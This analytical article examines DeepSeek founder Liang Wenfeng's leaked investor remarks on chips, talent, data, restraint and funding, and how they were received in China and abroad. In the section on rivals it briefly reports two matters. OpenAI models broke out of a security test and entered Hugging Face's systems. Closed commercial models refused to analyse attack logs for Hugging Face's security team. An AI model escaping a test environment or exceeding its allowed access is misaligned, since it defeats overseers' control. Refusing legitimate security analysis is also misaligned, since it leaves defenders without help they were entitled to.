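Independent evidence on talent partly supports him. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the American think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022, roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 28 percent worked in China and 42 percent in the United States. So at most six in ten of those educated in China could have been working there, which is not far from Liang's guess that slightly less than half of the cleverest stay. Among the top 2 percent of researchers, however, 12 percent worked in China and 57 percent in the United States. Such a large difference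 in the group most likely to produce new ideas is hard to reconcile with "almost no gap".

DeepSeek's own staff are better evidence for Liang's argument. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers named on DeepSeek papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. China can train people who build excellent models without sending them abroad first. The study can't show whether the same people would have done better work with more chips, which is the most important part of Liang's argument.

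### Money, data, copying and management

A laboratory needs a great many chips to lead, but Meta is the best example of why chips alone are not enough and a laboratory also has to use them well. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek, but when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it described one of the main models as comparable to DeepSeek's V3 in reasoning and coding.

Of the rival explanations, Liang comes closest to accepting a lack of money, since he counts low investment as one of the two causes of the chip shortage. He is less open about DeepSeek's own part in the shortage. The company took no outside capital until 2026, and he told an interviewer in 2024 that money wasn't the problem. If DeepSeek had raised money sooner, it might have bought more chips in 2024 and 2025, when Nvidia could still sell some less powerful chips to China. Its small stock was partly its own choice, though export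 controls also limited what it could buy.

Data is a more serious problem for his theory, because Liang himself says that solving AI at this stage comes down to labelling data. Models learn a good deal from examples that experts have written or marked, and he says these cost as much to produce in China as in the United States. DeepSeek can't afford to buy as many as the Americans do. It starts with the cheaper kinds, and half of its core researchers, "our most important people" in The Low Down's translation, spend their time labelling data.

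Having researchers prepare examples saves money, but if half of DeepSeek's best researchers are doing it, they have less time for the new ideas that Liang says the company needs. It may still be sensible when chips are scarce, since researchers can prepare examples while they wait for a turn on the cluster. Good labelling also takes judgement, and the people who build a model are well placed to see what it gets wrong.

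Later, an investor asks whether DeepSeek will spend more on this stage of training after the first round. Liang says it will, but that more money wouldn't speed up progress much. He says the Americans started earlier, Chinese laboratories had been working on it seriously for only about six months, and a team can expand only so fast. He sees the bottleneck as time, not money or chips, and expects China to have the problem fairly well under control within a year. This contradicts his earlier claim that every difference comes from computing power. The late start may have resulted from having fewer chips and less money, but buying chips now won't make up the lost time.

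Copying helps explain why the gap is so small. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a better one, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges linked to DeepSeek, about 1 percent of the roughly 16 million across all three. Even if the answers were long, DeepSeek's share would add up to a tiny fraction of the trillions of words in DeepSeek's training data. A small number of well-chosen examples can still be valuable late in training, but they can't account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

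If distillation matters more than these numbers suggest, Liang's "twentieth" is misleading, because part of the work took place on American chips. His three-month target would also be harder to reach, because a laboratory that learns from a rival's model has to wait for the rival to release it, and American companies are trying to block distillation.

Liang also gives investors some reason to suspect DeepSeek's management. He is proud that the company has no performance targets and little overtime, and that assigned work takes up no more than half of anyone's time. But he admits that he has begun to introduce departments and a stricter hierarchy because many things couldn't move forward without them. More chips wouldn't fix a lack of structure, which could explain unfinished products and slow releases. It wouldn't explain the gap with the United States, because nearly every other Chinese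 laboratory is also behind, including some that are run quite differently.

Wu objects more broadly that compute may explain most of the difference between models, but a useful legal or medical product also depends on a company's records, its procedures, and someone willing to take responsibility for mistakes. Liang's claim is much stronger if it covers only the largest models, where the chip shortage sets a limit that good management and better data can't remove. For ordinary products, the shortage is only one of several causes of the gap, and Chinese companies could make up a lot of ground without new chips.

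### The gap in December 2026

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors because of export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing, and the American crackdown on distillation. Nine months is in the middle of the 6 to 12 months that Liang gave in May and slightly longer than Epoch AI's average of seven. On the evidence so far, China is less than two years behind but not reliably within the three months that Liang wants.

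The narrow gap in October's benchmark scores is compatible with the warning in November. The scores measure models that Chinese laboratories trained with chips they already had, while Ahmed is concerned about the next generation. The rule on foreign data centres that took effect on 19 November will affect that generation most, because laboratories that rented advanced chips abroad must now find another way to train their larger models.

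DeepSeek's next model, V5, should be a good test of Liang's explanation. If the company gets enough chips to train V5 with at least 150 billion activated parameters and the model is still nine months behind, a lack of chips will be a much less convincing reason for the gap.

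## How the remarks were received in China

Chinese readers were mostly interested in what the transcript showed about Liang himself. Most of the praise was for his restraint, modesty and commitment to open models, rather than for his views on chips or the American lead in AI.

Many people had been waiting to read Liang's remarks. *elsewhere* wrote that the "legendary" meeting had been the most discussed part of its June article on DeepSeek's fundraising, and that sayings attributed to Liang had been circulating ever since. Li and Wen wrote that the PDF flooded social media once it appeared, and Feng (2026) also called it viral. Few figures accompany these descriptions. The counter on one admiring column, 数字力场's *梁文锋的8个“不”和1个“要”* (2026), reads 100,647, presumably the number of views.

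### Praise for what he refuses to do

Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, was one of the first well-known admirers of the remarks. He shared them on the social network Weibo shortly after 1 a.m. on 23 July. According to the games site Gamersky, he found them stirring and called them a Chinese story of tolerance and freedom from desire. His wording comes from a couplet associated with the 19th-century official Lin Zexu, in which the sea is great because it accepts every river and the cliff stands firm because it wants nothing. At that hour, elsewhere's 52 remarks were the main published version, so he had probably read a text that didn't mention Nvidia or Huawei.

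That selection shaped much of the later coverage. Its introduction pointed out how often Liang said "no" and listed the things he had ruled out. The next morning, 机构调研记 opened with nearly the same list. 金融界 carried a summary, also based on elsewhere's selection, whose headline named restraint, open source and low cost as his strategy for reaching AGI. These articles contained little about chips because elsewhere's selection had left out most of what he said about them.

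She Zongming, who wrote the column with the counter, summarised the list as eight "nos" and one "yes". Liang won't promote a myth of genius, maximise profit, close his models, fight for users or build the next super-app. He also won't work on video generation, 3D modelling or world models, which are AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. The "yes" is AGI. Many outlets repeated Liang's own metaphor for this, that the opportunities so far are sesame seeds and the watermelon is still to come.

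For She Zongming, restraint means being able to do something and choosing not to. His main evidence of Liang's restraint is High-Flyer, which he says grew from 1 billion yuan under management to 100 billion in five years. Liang could have used that success to make more money from trading, but he spent a billion yuan on 10,000 Nvidia chips when many people in the industry couldn't see why. She Zongming suspects that trading taught Liang to concentrate his bets on the most likely outcome instead of spreading them.

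It describes Liang's choices well, but he is an odd example of restraint, because he is restrained about products and prices but not about hardware. Buying 10,000 chips without a clear commercial use was a huge gamble, and in May he was still telling investors that he wanted as many cards as he could afford.

Liang's modesty appealed to people as much as his strategy did. Yao describes Liang's habit of setting an enormous goal while playing down his own importance, as when he tells investors he is trying to build AGI with a group of ordinary people. His privacy adds to the effect. So few photographs of him exist that readers of Yao's publication kept asking it to find a new one.

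Feng, writing in the South China Morning Post, attributes the transcript's appeal to a culture that values humility, discipline and long-term ambition. That may be part of it, but other founders made similar promises that month. On 10 July Yan Junjie of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, told staff he would take no salary until AGI arrived. He also promised them shares worth 4 percent of the company over four years, with another 1 percent for open-source developers. A day later Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, announced that the company would aim for AGI instead of quick revenue. National Business Daily, reporting on the two founders' letters, noted that both companies were publicly listed and that early shareholders were becoming free to sell. The founders therefore had an obvious reason to talk about the long term in public. Liang also had a reason to ask for patience, since he was raising money,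 but he probably sounded more sincere because he was speaking at a closed meeting.

### Good news about Huawei

Technology media focused on a different part of the remarks. 快科技 ran a headline about Huawei fully replacing Nvidia and based its whole article on the passages about Chinese chips. It described Liang as highly optimistic and said that industry changes and the export controls had created a rare opportunity for domestic suppliers.

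The article itself is more mixed than its headline. It includes Liang's caveats about a normal market, factory capacity and the four-to-one ratio. But it also quotes him as saying that Huawei's supernode can match Nvidia's systems on price, although he told the same investors to expect a higher price.

Others in the industry shared his confidence in Huawei. By the day it released GLM-5.2 in June, Zhipu had adapted the model to eight Chinese chip platforms. It expected Huawei's 950 supernode to become another strong base for the model later in the year, according to IT Home. Liang's opinion was newsworthy because DeepSeek was a demanding customer with no chips of its own to sell.

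Other outlets featured the shortage of computing power prominently, without softening it. Phoenix Tech opened its selection with six main points, and the fifth, labelled "compute reality", gave the size of DeepSeek's chip stock and the American lead. Li and Wen made the gap with the United States the fifth of their ten themes, and in their introduction they listed the timetable for catching up with OpenAI among the subjects the market cared about most. These editors treated a frank estimate from someone who trains large models as useful business information.

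The chip shortage was also already public knowledge. On 21 July, the day before the PDF spread, the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) market report *收评：集体反攻！科创50暴涨近11%，芯片产业链批量涨停* (2026) mentioned that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, had stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to its Kimi service. Demand for its new K3 model had brought its clusters close to their limit.

### The case against a "cyber saint"

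The most developed criticism was "Liang Wenfeng can't be a cyber saint" (*梁文锋当不成赛博圣人*, 2026), an essay in ChinaVenture, a publication about private investment. It says outsiders can't know what Liang really thinks, and criticises the image of him that the text and its admirers create. It argues that when a founder promises to give powerful technology to everyone, the public will treat him as a prophet whether he wants it or not. The essay calls this a campaign of myth-making and finds it suspicious that the text appeared more than a month after the funding was settled. The delay is weak evidence of a campaign, since an investor who leaked a recording could have caused it just as easily.

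To show how little Liang talked about money, ChinaVenture used AI to count his words. It found "open source" 45 times, "vision" 37 times and "restraint" 29 times, but "financing" and "listing" only twice each. It also found only three uses of "profit", but the word occurs six times in Li and Wen's short section on open source alone. She Zongming counted five uses of "restraint", which is also too low, since Li and Wen print at least one that isn't among the five he quotes. These totals aren't reliable enough to support an argument about Liang's priorities. Even if they were, ChinaVenture also counted 58 uses of "cost", and Liang explained his profit margin in detail, so he was hardly avoiding the subject of money.

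ChinaVenture's main argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that Liang's restraint may not last. He calls it a strategy and defends it with costs, payback times and the chance of reaching AGI, so he could abandon it once something else seemed to work better. ChinaVenture cites David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions, and doubts that calculated restraint would survive the pressures around a technology as powerful as AGI. It compares Liang to Prometheus, who gave people fire, and warns that he could turn into Zeus. Liang's AI still runs on his own chips, and his company decides when to keep it running and when to shut it down.

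Liang's pricing is the best test of this. In Li and Wen's version, he says customers would use about as much of DeepSeek's service if he raised the price by half, or even doubled it. If he is right, doubling the price on annual revenue of $400 million would bring in nearly $400 million more at almost no extra cost. But he also says the present price is low enough that other companies can't make a profit by running DeepSeek's open models. The low price is therefore both generous to customers and bad for competitors.

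Open models also limit what Liang can charge. He explains that if DeepSeek tried to earn 100 times its costs, another company could run the same model, earn 20 times its costs and undercut him. This limit doesn't depend on his character, because DeepSeek can't take back the models it has already released. ChinaVenture's image of a fire that the company can put out is therefore wrong for those models. It fits future models much better, because Liang could change his mind about his promise to make the strongest ones open too.

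ChinaVenture concludes that AGI needs an institution to restrain its owners. Its example is DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014. According to the essay, Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, insisted on writing an independent oversight board into the sale, while Liang has apparently never considered the question. The writer admits that DeepMind's safeguard ended in compromise and that nobody knows what a better institution would look like. The example shows that good intentions aren't enough and that a contract may not be either. The writer ends by calling Liang a rare pioneer whose openness gave Chinese AI a different path.

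### The hedge fund and the votes

The essay says little about Liang's quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, the most awkward part of his story for anyone who admires his attitude to profit. DeepSeek could ignore revenue for three years because High-Flyer paid its bills, and a hedge fund exists to make as much money as possible. Small investors do much of the trading on China's stock exchanges, and many resent quantitative funds, which they accuse of using faster computers to profit at their expense. A talk about restraint from the owner of such a fund could sound hypocritical to someone who had lost money that way.

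Liang's defenders can answer that what matters is how he spent the money. It paid for research that anyone can now use, and he put about another 20 billion yuan of his own into the first round. His promise about reasonable profit also applied to DeepSeek, and he never claimed to run High-Flyer on the same principle. This is a fair defence of his sincerity, but most founders don't own a hedge fund, so they can't easily copy him. His remark that Zhipu's openness feels forced is also a little unkind, because Zhipu has to satisfy shareholders who can sell at any time.

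The other objection concerns Liang's control of DeepSeek. The first round gave outside investors almost no votes. Liang has his own shares and manages the partnership that holds most of the outside investors' shares. If he also controls the older partnership, which has about 60 percent of DeepSeek, he has more than 99 percent of the votes. No other shareholder could stop him from closing the models or raising prices.

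DeepSeek's legal form wouldn't stop him either. DeepSeek has no obligation comparable to that of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. In Phoenix Tech's selection, Liang says the company's vision organises everything it does and that nobody has written it down. An unwritten vision can work well in a small team that shares it, but a successor could drop it without breaking any rule.

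The best reply is in Liang's own remarks, where he says he doesn't decide everything himself and that his authority rests on consensus. He also calls keeping the team together the one interest he can't give up. If that's true, the researchers have a kind of veto, because they joined for the vision and could leave if he abandoned it. Concentrated control also protects the vision from investors who might prefer quicker profits.

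But the staff's veto should weaken as the company grows. She Zongming, though admiring, asks whether a culture with little overtime and no performance targets can survive thousands of employees and perhaps a stock-market listing. He also asks what happens if continual learning doesn't lead to AGI, and whether DeepSeek could change course if a rival reached AGI through world models. Nearly everything Liang has given up is justified only if he has chosen the right route. He holds almost all the votes, so if the route is wrong, it would be up to him to admit it.

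### Rivals and share prices

Of the companies Liang named, Zhipu had the most to object to. On the evening of 23 July it published a Weibo post on the value of open source. The post was about a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though it looked like a reply to Liang. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to IT Home, Hugging Face's security team found that commercial closed models refused to analyse logs containing real attack code, so it ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 records in hours.

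Zhipu's post didn't mention Liang, and it argued for openness differently. Zhipu was advertising a practical benefit to customers, while Liang had talked about his original intentions. A user who needs to analyse an attack gets the same benefit from either company.

Tencent, a competitor Liang had discussed, was also one of DeepSeek's largest new investors. Its news site published 118 of his remarks, which suggests that the company didn't mind people reading them.

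Share prices give little sign that investors celebrated his views on Chinese chips. On 23 July chip companies led the falls in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Hua Hong, a chip manufacturer, lost more than 12 percent and SMIC more than 6 percent, according to 第一财经's *收盘｜沪指涨0.25% 锂电产业链、电工电网走强* (2026). Designers of AI processors were also among the worst performers, on a day when more than 4,200 shares rose. Huawei isn't listed, but SMIC should have been one of the main winners if investors had decided that Huawei could replace Nvidia.

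Investors didn't necessarily take his remarks as bad news either. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology board, fell 3.78 percent on 23 July, but it had jumped 10.73 percent on the 21st, before the transcript spread, so some investors may have been taking profits. In *A股这一幕，7月连跌以来首次出现！什么信号？*, 赵 (Zhao Yun, 2026) gives two explanations that were circulating, neither of which involves Liang.

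One was the listing of CXMT, a large memory-chip maker, due on 27 July. Some short-term traders wanted to sell their chip shares by Friday, before the listing. Others wanted to sell before them, on Thursday, and a third group tried to get ahead of both by selling on Wednesday. The simpler explanation was that too many investors already owned technology shares and trading had dried up. Turnover fell by 458 billion yuan that day, to 2.2 trillion. Technology shares had also done poorly on Wednesday, hours before the PDF began to circulate, so Zhao's explanations fit the timing better than the leak does. The Huawei headline in 快科技 came out at 3.43 on Thursday afternoon, after the exchanges had closed.

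### Were the remarks politically awkward?

Foreign reports often suggested that Liang had embarrassed the Chinese government, which wants the country to rely on its own technology. Only a few of his remarks give any support to this view.

Admitting that China was behind was not especially sensitive. Li and Wen's newspaper, which belongs to a state-owned media group in Chengdu, mentioned the gap in computing power in a heading. Jiemian, which published its own version of the transcript, belongs to a state-owned group in Shanghai. Liang's explanation was also easy for officials to accept. He blamed a shortage of chips, for which Washington was partly responsible, and said that Chinese researchers were nearly as good as American ones and that Chinese chips would soon be good enough.

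Liang's wish for Nvidia's chips was more awkward, because Beijing has encouraged companies to buy Chinese ones. But the outlet with the most enthusiastic headline about Huawei still printed his view that domestic chips would struggle if he could freely buy Nvidia's. Huxiu published the long version of the remarks on the morning of 23 July, warning readers only that it was unconfirmed and might contain errors. This suggests that editors probably didn't expect the subject as a whole to cause trouble.

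Some editors left out the "noncompliant cards", the card count and the coming batches of Nvidia machines, and the original WeChat post disappeared. This is the best evidence that the remarks were sensitive. Politics could explain all of it, but so could fear of a legal complaint or respect for the host's plea for secrecy.

That officials were angry is therefore only inferred from editors' choices and a missing post. Anger is more plausible over the remarks about Nvidia purchases than over those about the gap with the United States, because China's state-backed AI fund had just become a DeepSeek shareholder. Officials might have disliked reading that a company they had invested in could buy noncompliant chips and was taking Huawei's mainly to help Huawei improve its software.

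## The pause in DeepSeek's second funding round

DeepSeek was about to sign agreements with a second group of outside investors when the transcript spread on 22 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the company had suspended the deal. Fan and Li, whose article Fortune also published, heard from unnamed people that DeepSeek had orally told some prospective investors that the signing they expected in the coming days would not go ahead. The same people said DeepSeek might resume the process later. The negotiations could still change, and it was unclear whether the company had told all the prospective investors.

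The talks were then only a couple of weeks old. *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) reported on 15 July that they had begun. According to Bloomberg, DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation (before the new cash) of at least 480 billion, 37 percent above the 351 billion at which the first round had closed a month earlier. Other reports gave a valuation of 500 billion, which may be the same price with the new money included, since adding 10 or 20 billion to 480 billion gives 490 or 500 billion.

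DeepSeek was also preparing to list its shares in China. It planned to finish its accounts by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027, and start trading in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, published a week before the leak.

### Why DeepSeek stopped

Bloomberg's sources said the suspension stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration over online reports of what he had told the first investors. They gave no other reason, though "in part" implies there was one. The evidence for the pause is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because a would-be investor who got the call would know for certain that the signing was off but would probably know Liang's mood only second-hand.

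Later articles often dropped the qualification, though DoNews still called Liang's displeasure one of the reasons for the pause. 中财网's *DeepSeek二轮融资突然暂停 5000亿估值计划生变* (2026), a brief item posted just after midnight in China, called it the main reason. An article from Phoenix later that morning went much further, saying in its headline that Liang was angry with investors for leaking an internal document. It also said that he had ordered his team to review how DeepSeek disclosed information and communicated with investors, and that preparations for the listing had stopped.

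The Phoenix article cites Bloomberg, but the Bloomberg text in Fortune mentions neither a review nor a halt to the listing. Phoenix may have had another source, though it names none. An article reposted by the share-trading service Webull contradicts Phoenix on the halt, saying the pause had reportedly not stopped the listing preparations.

The least reliable version is an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak* (2026), which says that Liang's remarks revealed the "illegal acquisition" of American chips, confirmed US allegations and triggered regulatory scrutiny in both countries. Bloomberg reported none of this, and Liang's remark about "noncompliant cards" doesn't establish it. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views.

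Political pressure is a more serious alternative explanation for the pause. Hsiao (2026) is headlined *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny*, and the article on Webull calls any public admission of reliance on Nvidia politically delicate. Officials could have told DeepSeek to keep quiet for a while without the investors knowing. But the only evidence for this is the timing, and later events make it less likely. The talks reopened within two weeks, and two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, later joined the round. They are unlikely to have done so if the government had objected to it.

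The stock market could also have contributed to the pause, because Chinese technology shares fell sharply on 23 July. Investors might then have pushed for a lower price, or DeepSeek might have preferred to wait. If so, the problem soon passed, since the valuation was no lower when the talks resumed. DeepSeek may instead have paused to arrange the bigger deal it eventually got. That explanation fits the outcome better than it fits the timing, because reports of a target above 50 billion yuan appeared only in October.

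Liang's frustration remains the best-supported reason for the pause. It is plausible partly because DeepSeek already had more money than it could quickly spend on chips, so pausing the deal did him little harm.

### What the leak could cost

The first investors got privileged access to DeepSeek's financial information and priority in later rounds, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). DeepSeek therefore has to keep sharing information with them, and it can't easily drop an investor it no longer trusts. Besides whoever made the recording, at least one investor caused DeepSeek trouble by confirming to Li and Wen that the text was genuine, which made it much harder to dismiss.

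Liang can protect himself by saying less, but that would also hurt the investors who kept quiet. They can neither vote nor sell, so they depend heavily on what he is willing to explain. The May meeting was valuable to them because he talked freely about margins, chips and what might go wrong.

The leak also let the second group of investors read what Liang had told the first. Some of it was awkward for a company asking for more money. He had said that the cash would be difficult to spend and that a full turn to commercial business was probably very far off. Some readers didn't realise that the remarks were two months old. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, Lin Sinan, 2026), published in a Hangzhou newspaper on 24 July, described the meeting as recent and placed it during the second round. This made Liang's remarks to people who had since invested look like a sales pitch to prospective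 second-round investors.

Another problem for a company preparing to list is that outsiders can compare its published accounts with its founder's private remarks. On one point, Liang's remarks match the reported figures. In August, 华尔街见闻 reported that DeepSeek had a gross margin of 82.9 percent on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Direct costs were therefore 17.1 percent of revenue, so revenue was almost six times those costs, as Liang had told the investors.

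The company as a whole was still losing money. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026), an article by Tencent Tech, reports revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million yuan for the first seven months of 2026. That is about $120 million in revenue a year, far less than the $400 million or more that The Information reported for the summer. The figures could both be right, because companies often annualise revenue by multiplying the latest month by 12, but that month would then account for nearly half of the seven months' revenue.

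Liang's phrase "noncompliant cards" would be harder to deal with in a listing, because lawyers preparing the documents would have to find out what he meant and whether it created a risk for new shareholders. If a supplier was breaking American rules, the publicity also gave it a good reason to stop selling to DeepSeek. But apart from the OECD's unsupported summary, the reports on the pause mention no new investigation or lost supplier.

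### A much larger round

The talks had resumed by 5 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). Dealmakers told the Chinese magazine Caijing that they expected to sign in late August, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026). The round was still open in October, when TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported increasingly large sums. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that company records showed the new investors in November.

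| Date of report | Size of the round | Pre-money valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | at least 10 billion yuan | at least 480 billion yuan | Fan and Li |
| 5 August | 50 billion | about 500 billion | TechNode |
| 8 October | at least 80 billion, nearly secured | not given | TechNode |
| 22 October | about 100 billion | not given | Global Times |
| 20 November | about 105.5 billion | about 510 billion | Yicai Global |

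The last valuation is the post-money figure of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) minus the 105.5 billion yuan of new money. DeepSeek had not disclosed the amount raised, and it isn't in the records, but they allow a partial check. The company's registered capital rose from about 16.5 million to 19.9 million yuan, so the new investors own about 17 percent. Investing 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion would buy the same share. This confirms the ratio between the two figures, though both could be too high or too low by the same proportion.

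The leak clearly did DeepSeek no lasting harm with investors. The company raised about twice as much as in the first round, at a price about 45 percent higher, and Yicai Global attributes the round's growth to overwhelming demand. The pause lasted less than two weeks. The deal took about three more months to complete, probably in large part because there were so many more investors to bring in.

DeepSeek wanted the money mainly for computing power. Global Times cites an analyst who thought DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion total parameters and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. Models of that size would use a lot of cash if DeepSeek could get the chips. The company also wanted money to recruit and keep staff. In September it advertised 150 jobs when it had about 300 employees, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程*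 (2026).

Tencent and three funds backed by CATL were the largest contributors, each providing about 9.6 percent of the money, or roughly 10 billion yuan. China Mobile and a company belonging to the broker CITIC Securities each put in about 8 billion, and the investment firm Monolith put in slightly less. Other contributors included the delivery company Meituan, the phone maker Vivo and the carmaker Geely. Liang had supplied about two-fifths of the first round, but he is not among the five largest contributors to the second.

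### Dealing with more than twenty investors

DeepSeek's list of shareholders gives no sign that the company decided to trust fewer people after the leak. Press reports named nine outside investors in the first round, and Yicai Global names 22 in the second. At least seven of the original nine invested again. If Liang blamed one of them for the leak, he either forgave it or couldn't exclude it, since the first investors had priority in later rounds.

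The new investors hold their 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a single partnership, as most of the first group did. Yicai Global doesn't say who manages it or whether its members have votes. Even if they do, they are unlikely to threaten Liang's control. The new shares would reduce his direct holding from 31 to about 26 percent and the older partnership's from 60 to about 50, assuming neither bought or sold any. If he controls the older partnership, he still controls about three-quarters of the company, not counting the partnerships that hold the outsiders' money.

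Tencent Tech reported in September that the new investors might have to keep their shares for three years instead of five, and attributed the change to listing requirements, not to the leak. Company records would not show whether the review of investor communications that Phoenix described took place, or whether DeepSeek now tells its investors less.

### The listing

Preparations for the listing continued on roughly the original timetable. On 9 September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare it for the STAR Market, Shanghai's technology board, according to 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026). A source told another Chinese newspaper the same day that CITIC was examining the company's affairs but had not yet signed a formal agreement to coach it. In China, a broker normally has to register that coaching before a company can apply to list, so the process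 was still at an early stage. No application had been reported by early December, which is consistent with the plan to finish the accounts first.

A company related to CITIC became one of the biggest investors in the second round, so the broker has an interest in a high share price as well as in its fee. That is a reason to be cautious about optimistic forecasts from people close to the deal. One unnamed insider told Tencent Tech that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, and Tencent is also a large shareholder.

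Shares in Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January, at one point reached more than 25 times their issue price. The hope of a similar rise helps explain why investors overlooked the leak. DeepSeek's latest valuation is already about 750 times its annual revenue, if the first seven months are typical, so the new investors are paying for its research and the chance of a listing like Zhipu's. They knew before the leak that Liang had no interest in quick profits.

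Liang's own reason for listing has more to do with keeping staff. Reuters' sources said he wanted to use the proceeds to offer key researchers better share incentives, because ByteDance and Xiaomi had been hiring them away. But a listing would also bring in public shareholders, who could sell whenever they liked and would expect regular financial reports.

DeepSeek has said almost nothing publicly about any of this. It didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the listing in September or comment to Global Times on the funding in October. The main reports on the listing and the funding quote no new public statement from Liang. They rely on unnamed people to describe his intentions, as Bloomberg did in July when it reported his frustration.

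## How the remarks were read abroad

Many people outside China probably first came across the remarks in a story about DeepSeek's fundraising. Fan and Li reported the pause in the company's second funding round and gave the transcript only a few lines. They warned that Bloomberg had not verified it, and cited Chinese media reports that Liang had talked about relying on Nvidia and about China's persistent lag. They did not mention the restraint that had charmed so many Chinese readers.

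Some outlets repeated the story with less caution. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, attributed the remarks to Liang without qualification and wrote that he had told the prospective backers about the pause himself. Bloomberg had said only that the company told them. In Taiwan, TechNews ran the headline that Huawei could break free of Nvidia within a year and that compute was the only gap between China and the United States. Liang's one-year forecast was about people's doubts over Chinese chip software, a much narrower claim. Feng, writing for a Hong Kong newspaper, was closer to the mainland press and focused on restraint, low prices and open models.

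Specialist newsletters took the text more seriously. Sinocism published its English translation beside the Chinese so that readers could compare them. Trivium China, which advises companies on Chinese policy, told subscribers that compute was the "one thing" keeping the country's top laboratories from catching up. OODA Loop, an American technology and security site, made the same main point and also carried an admiring comment comparing Liang's understanding of AI to Daoist philosophy.

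### ChinaTalk's reading

The fullest foreign commentary came from ChinaTalk, which had followed DeepSeek since before R1. ChinaTalk thought Liang sincerely held an unusual set of beliefs, and found his conviction hard to doubt when he had put so much of his own money behind it. Liang spoke of a "historic mission" when describing how China would escape its dependence on foreign hardware, and ChinaTalk concluded that he had more or less accepted the role of national champion. It thought he saw the value of helping Beijing with technological independence but didn't want DeepSeek to become an arm of the state.

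Liang told the investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, because the Communist Party has so much power over a small laboratory, and thinks he was promising to be careful with the investors' money. He may still have meant it literally. Although the state's AI fund had just agreed to invest nearly a billion yuan in DeepSeek, buying shares in a successful company is different from rescuing a failed one.

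ChinaTalk also noticed how unhurried Liang sounds. He thinks machine intelligence still has a very long way to go, and his staff rarely work overtime. ChinaTalk points out that a company that is behind has an interest in hoping the race is far from over. That is a reason for caution about the rest of his remarks too, because a founder in that position will naturally prefer a theory in which today's lead doesn't matter much.

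ChinaTalk compares Liang with Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google to get resources for his research, found that he no longer had the deciding vote, and resigned in August 2026. Liang raised money on terms that left him in control. ChinaTalk uses the comparison to explain why he would not want anyone to be able to restrain him, whereas ChinaVenture's essay had used DeepMind to argue that someone should be able to.

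ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four hours. The transcript is imperfect and probably missing some passages, but it is unlikely to be missing a whole subject. Investors at a funding meeting also had little reason to ask about the dangers. Still, Liang chose his own topics for two and a half hours and spent much of that time on AGI. The omission therefore suggests that danger isn't central to how he explains his work, though it doesn't show that he thinks there is none.

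The omission matters more because Liang intends to give his strongest models away, and nobody can recall a model once other people have copied it. American officials were worried about this when the transcript spread. Fortune (2026) reported that they were considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident. Several leaders of American AI companies opposed the idea, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI clearly implied to journalists on 23 July that he did too.

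### Evidence that the controls work

The remarks are most useful abroad to people arguing about American export controls. They are especially strong evidence for those who think the controls work, because in January 2025 Liang's company had seemed to prove that clever engineers could do without the best chips. Sixteen months later he was telling investors that he had the people, the methods and the money, but couldn't find enough chips to buy. There was a kind of model he wanted to train but couldn't. If the laboratory best known for saving compute is still short of it, other Chinese laboratories are unlikely to have solved the shortage through efficiency.

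His account also suggests that the damage builds up, because researchers with few chips get less practice and he expects the shortage to last through 2028. On this view the controls can succeed even if China builds good models, as long as they keep its laboratories from running the largest experiments while American ones run them every week.

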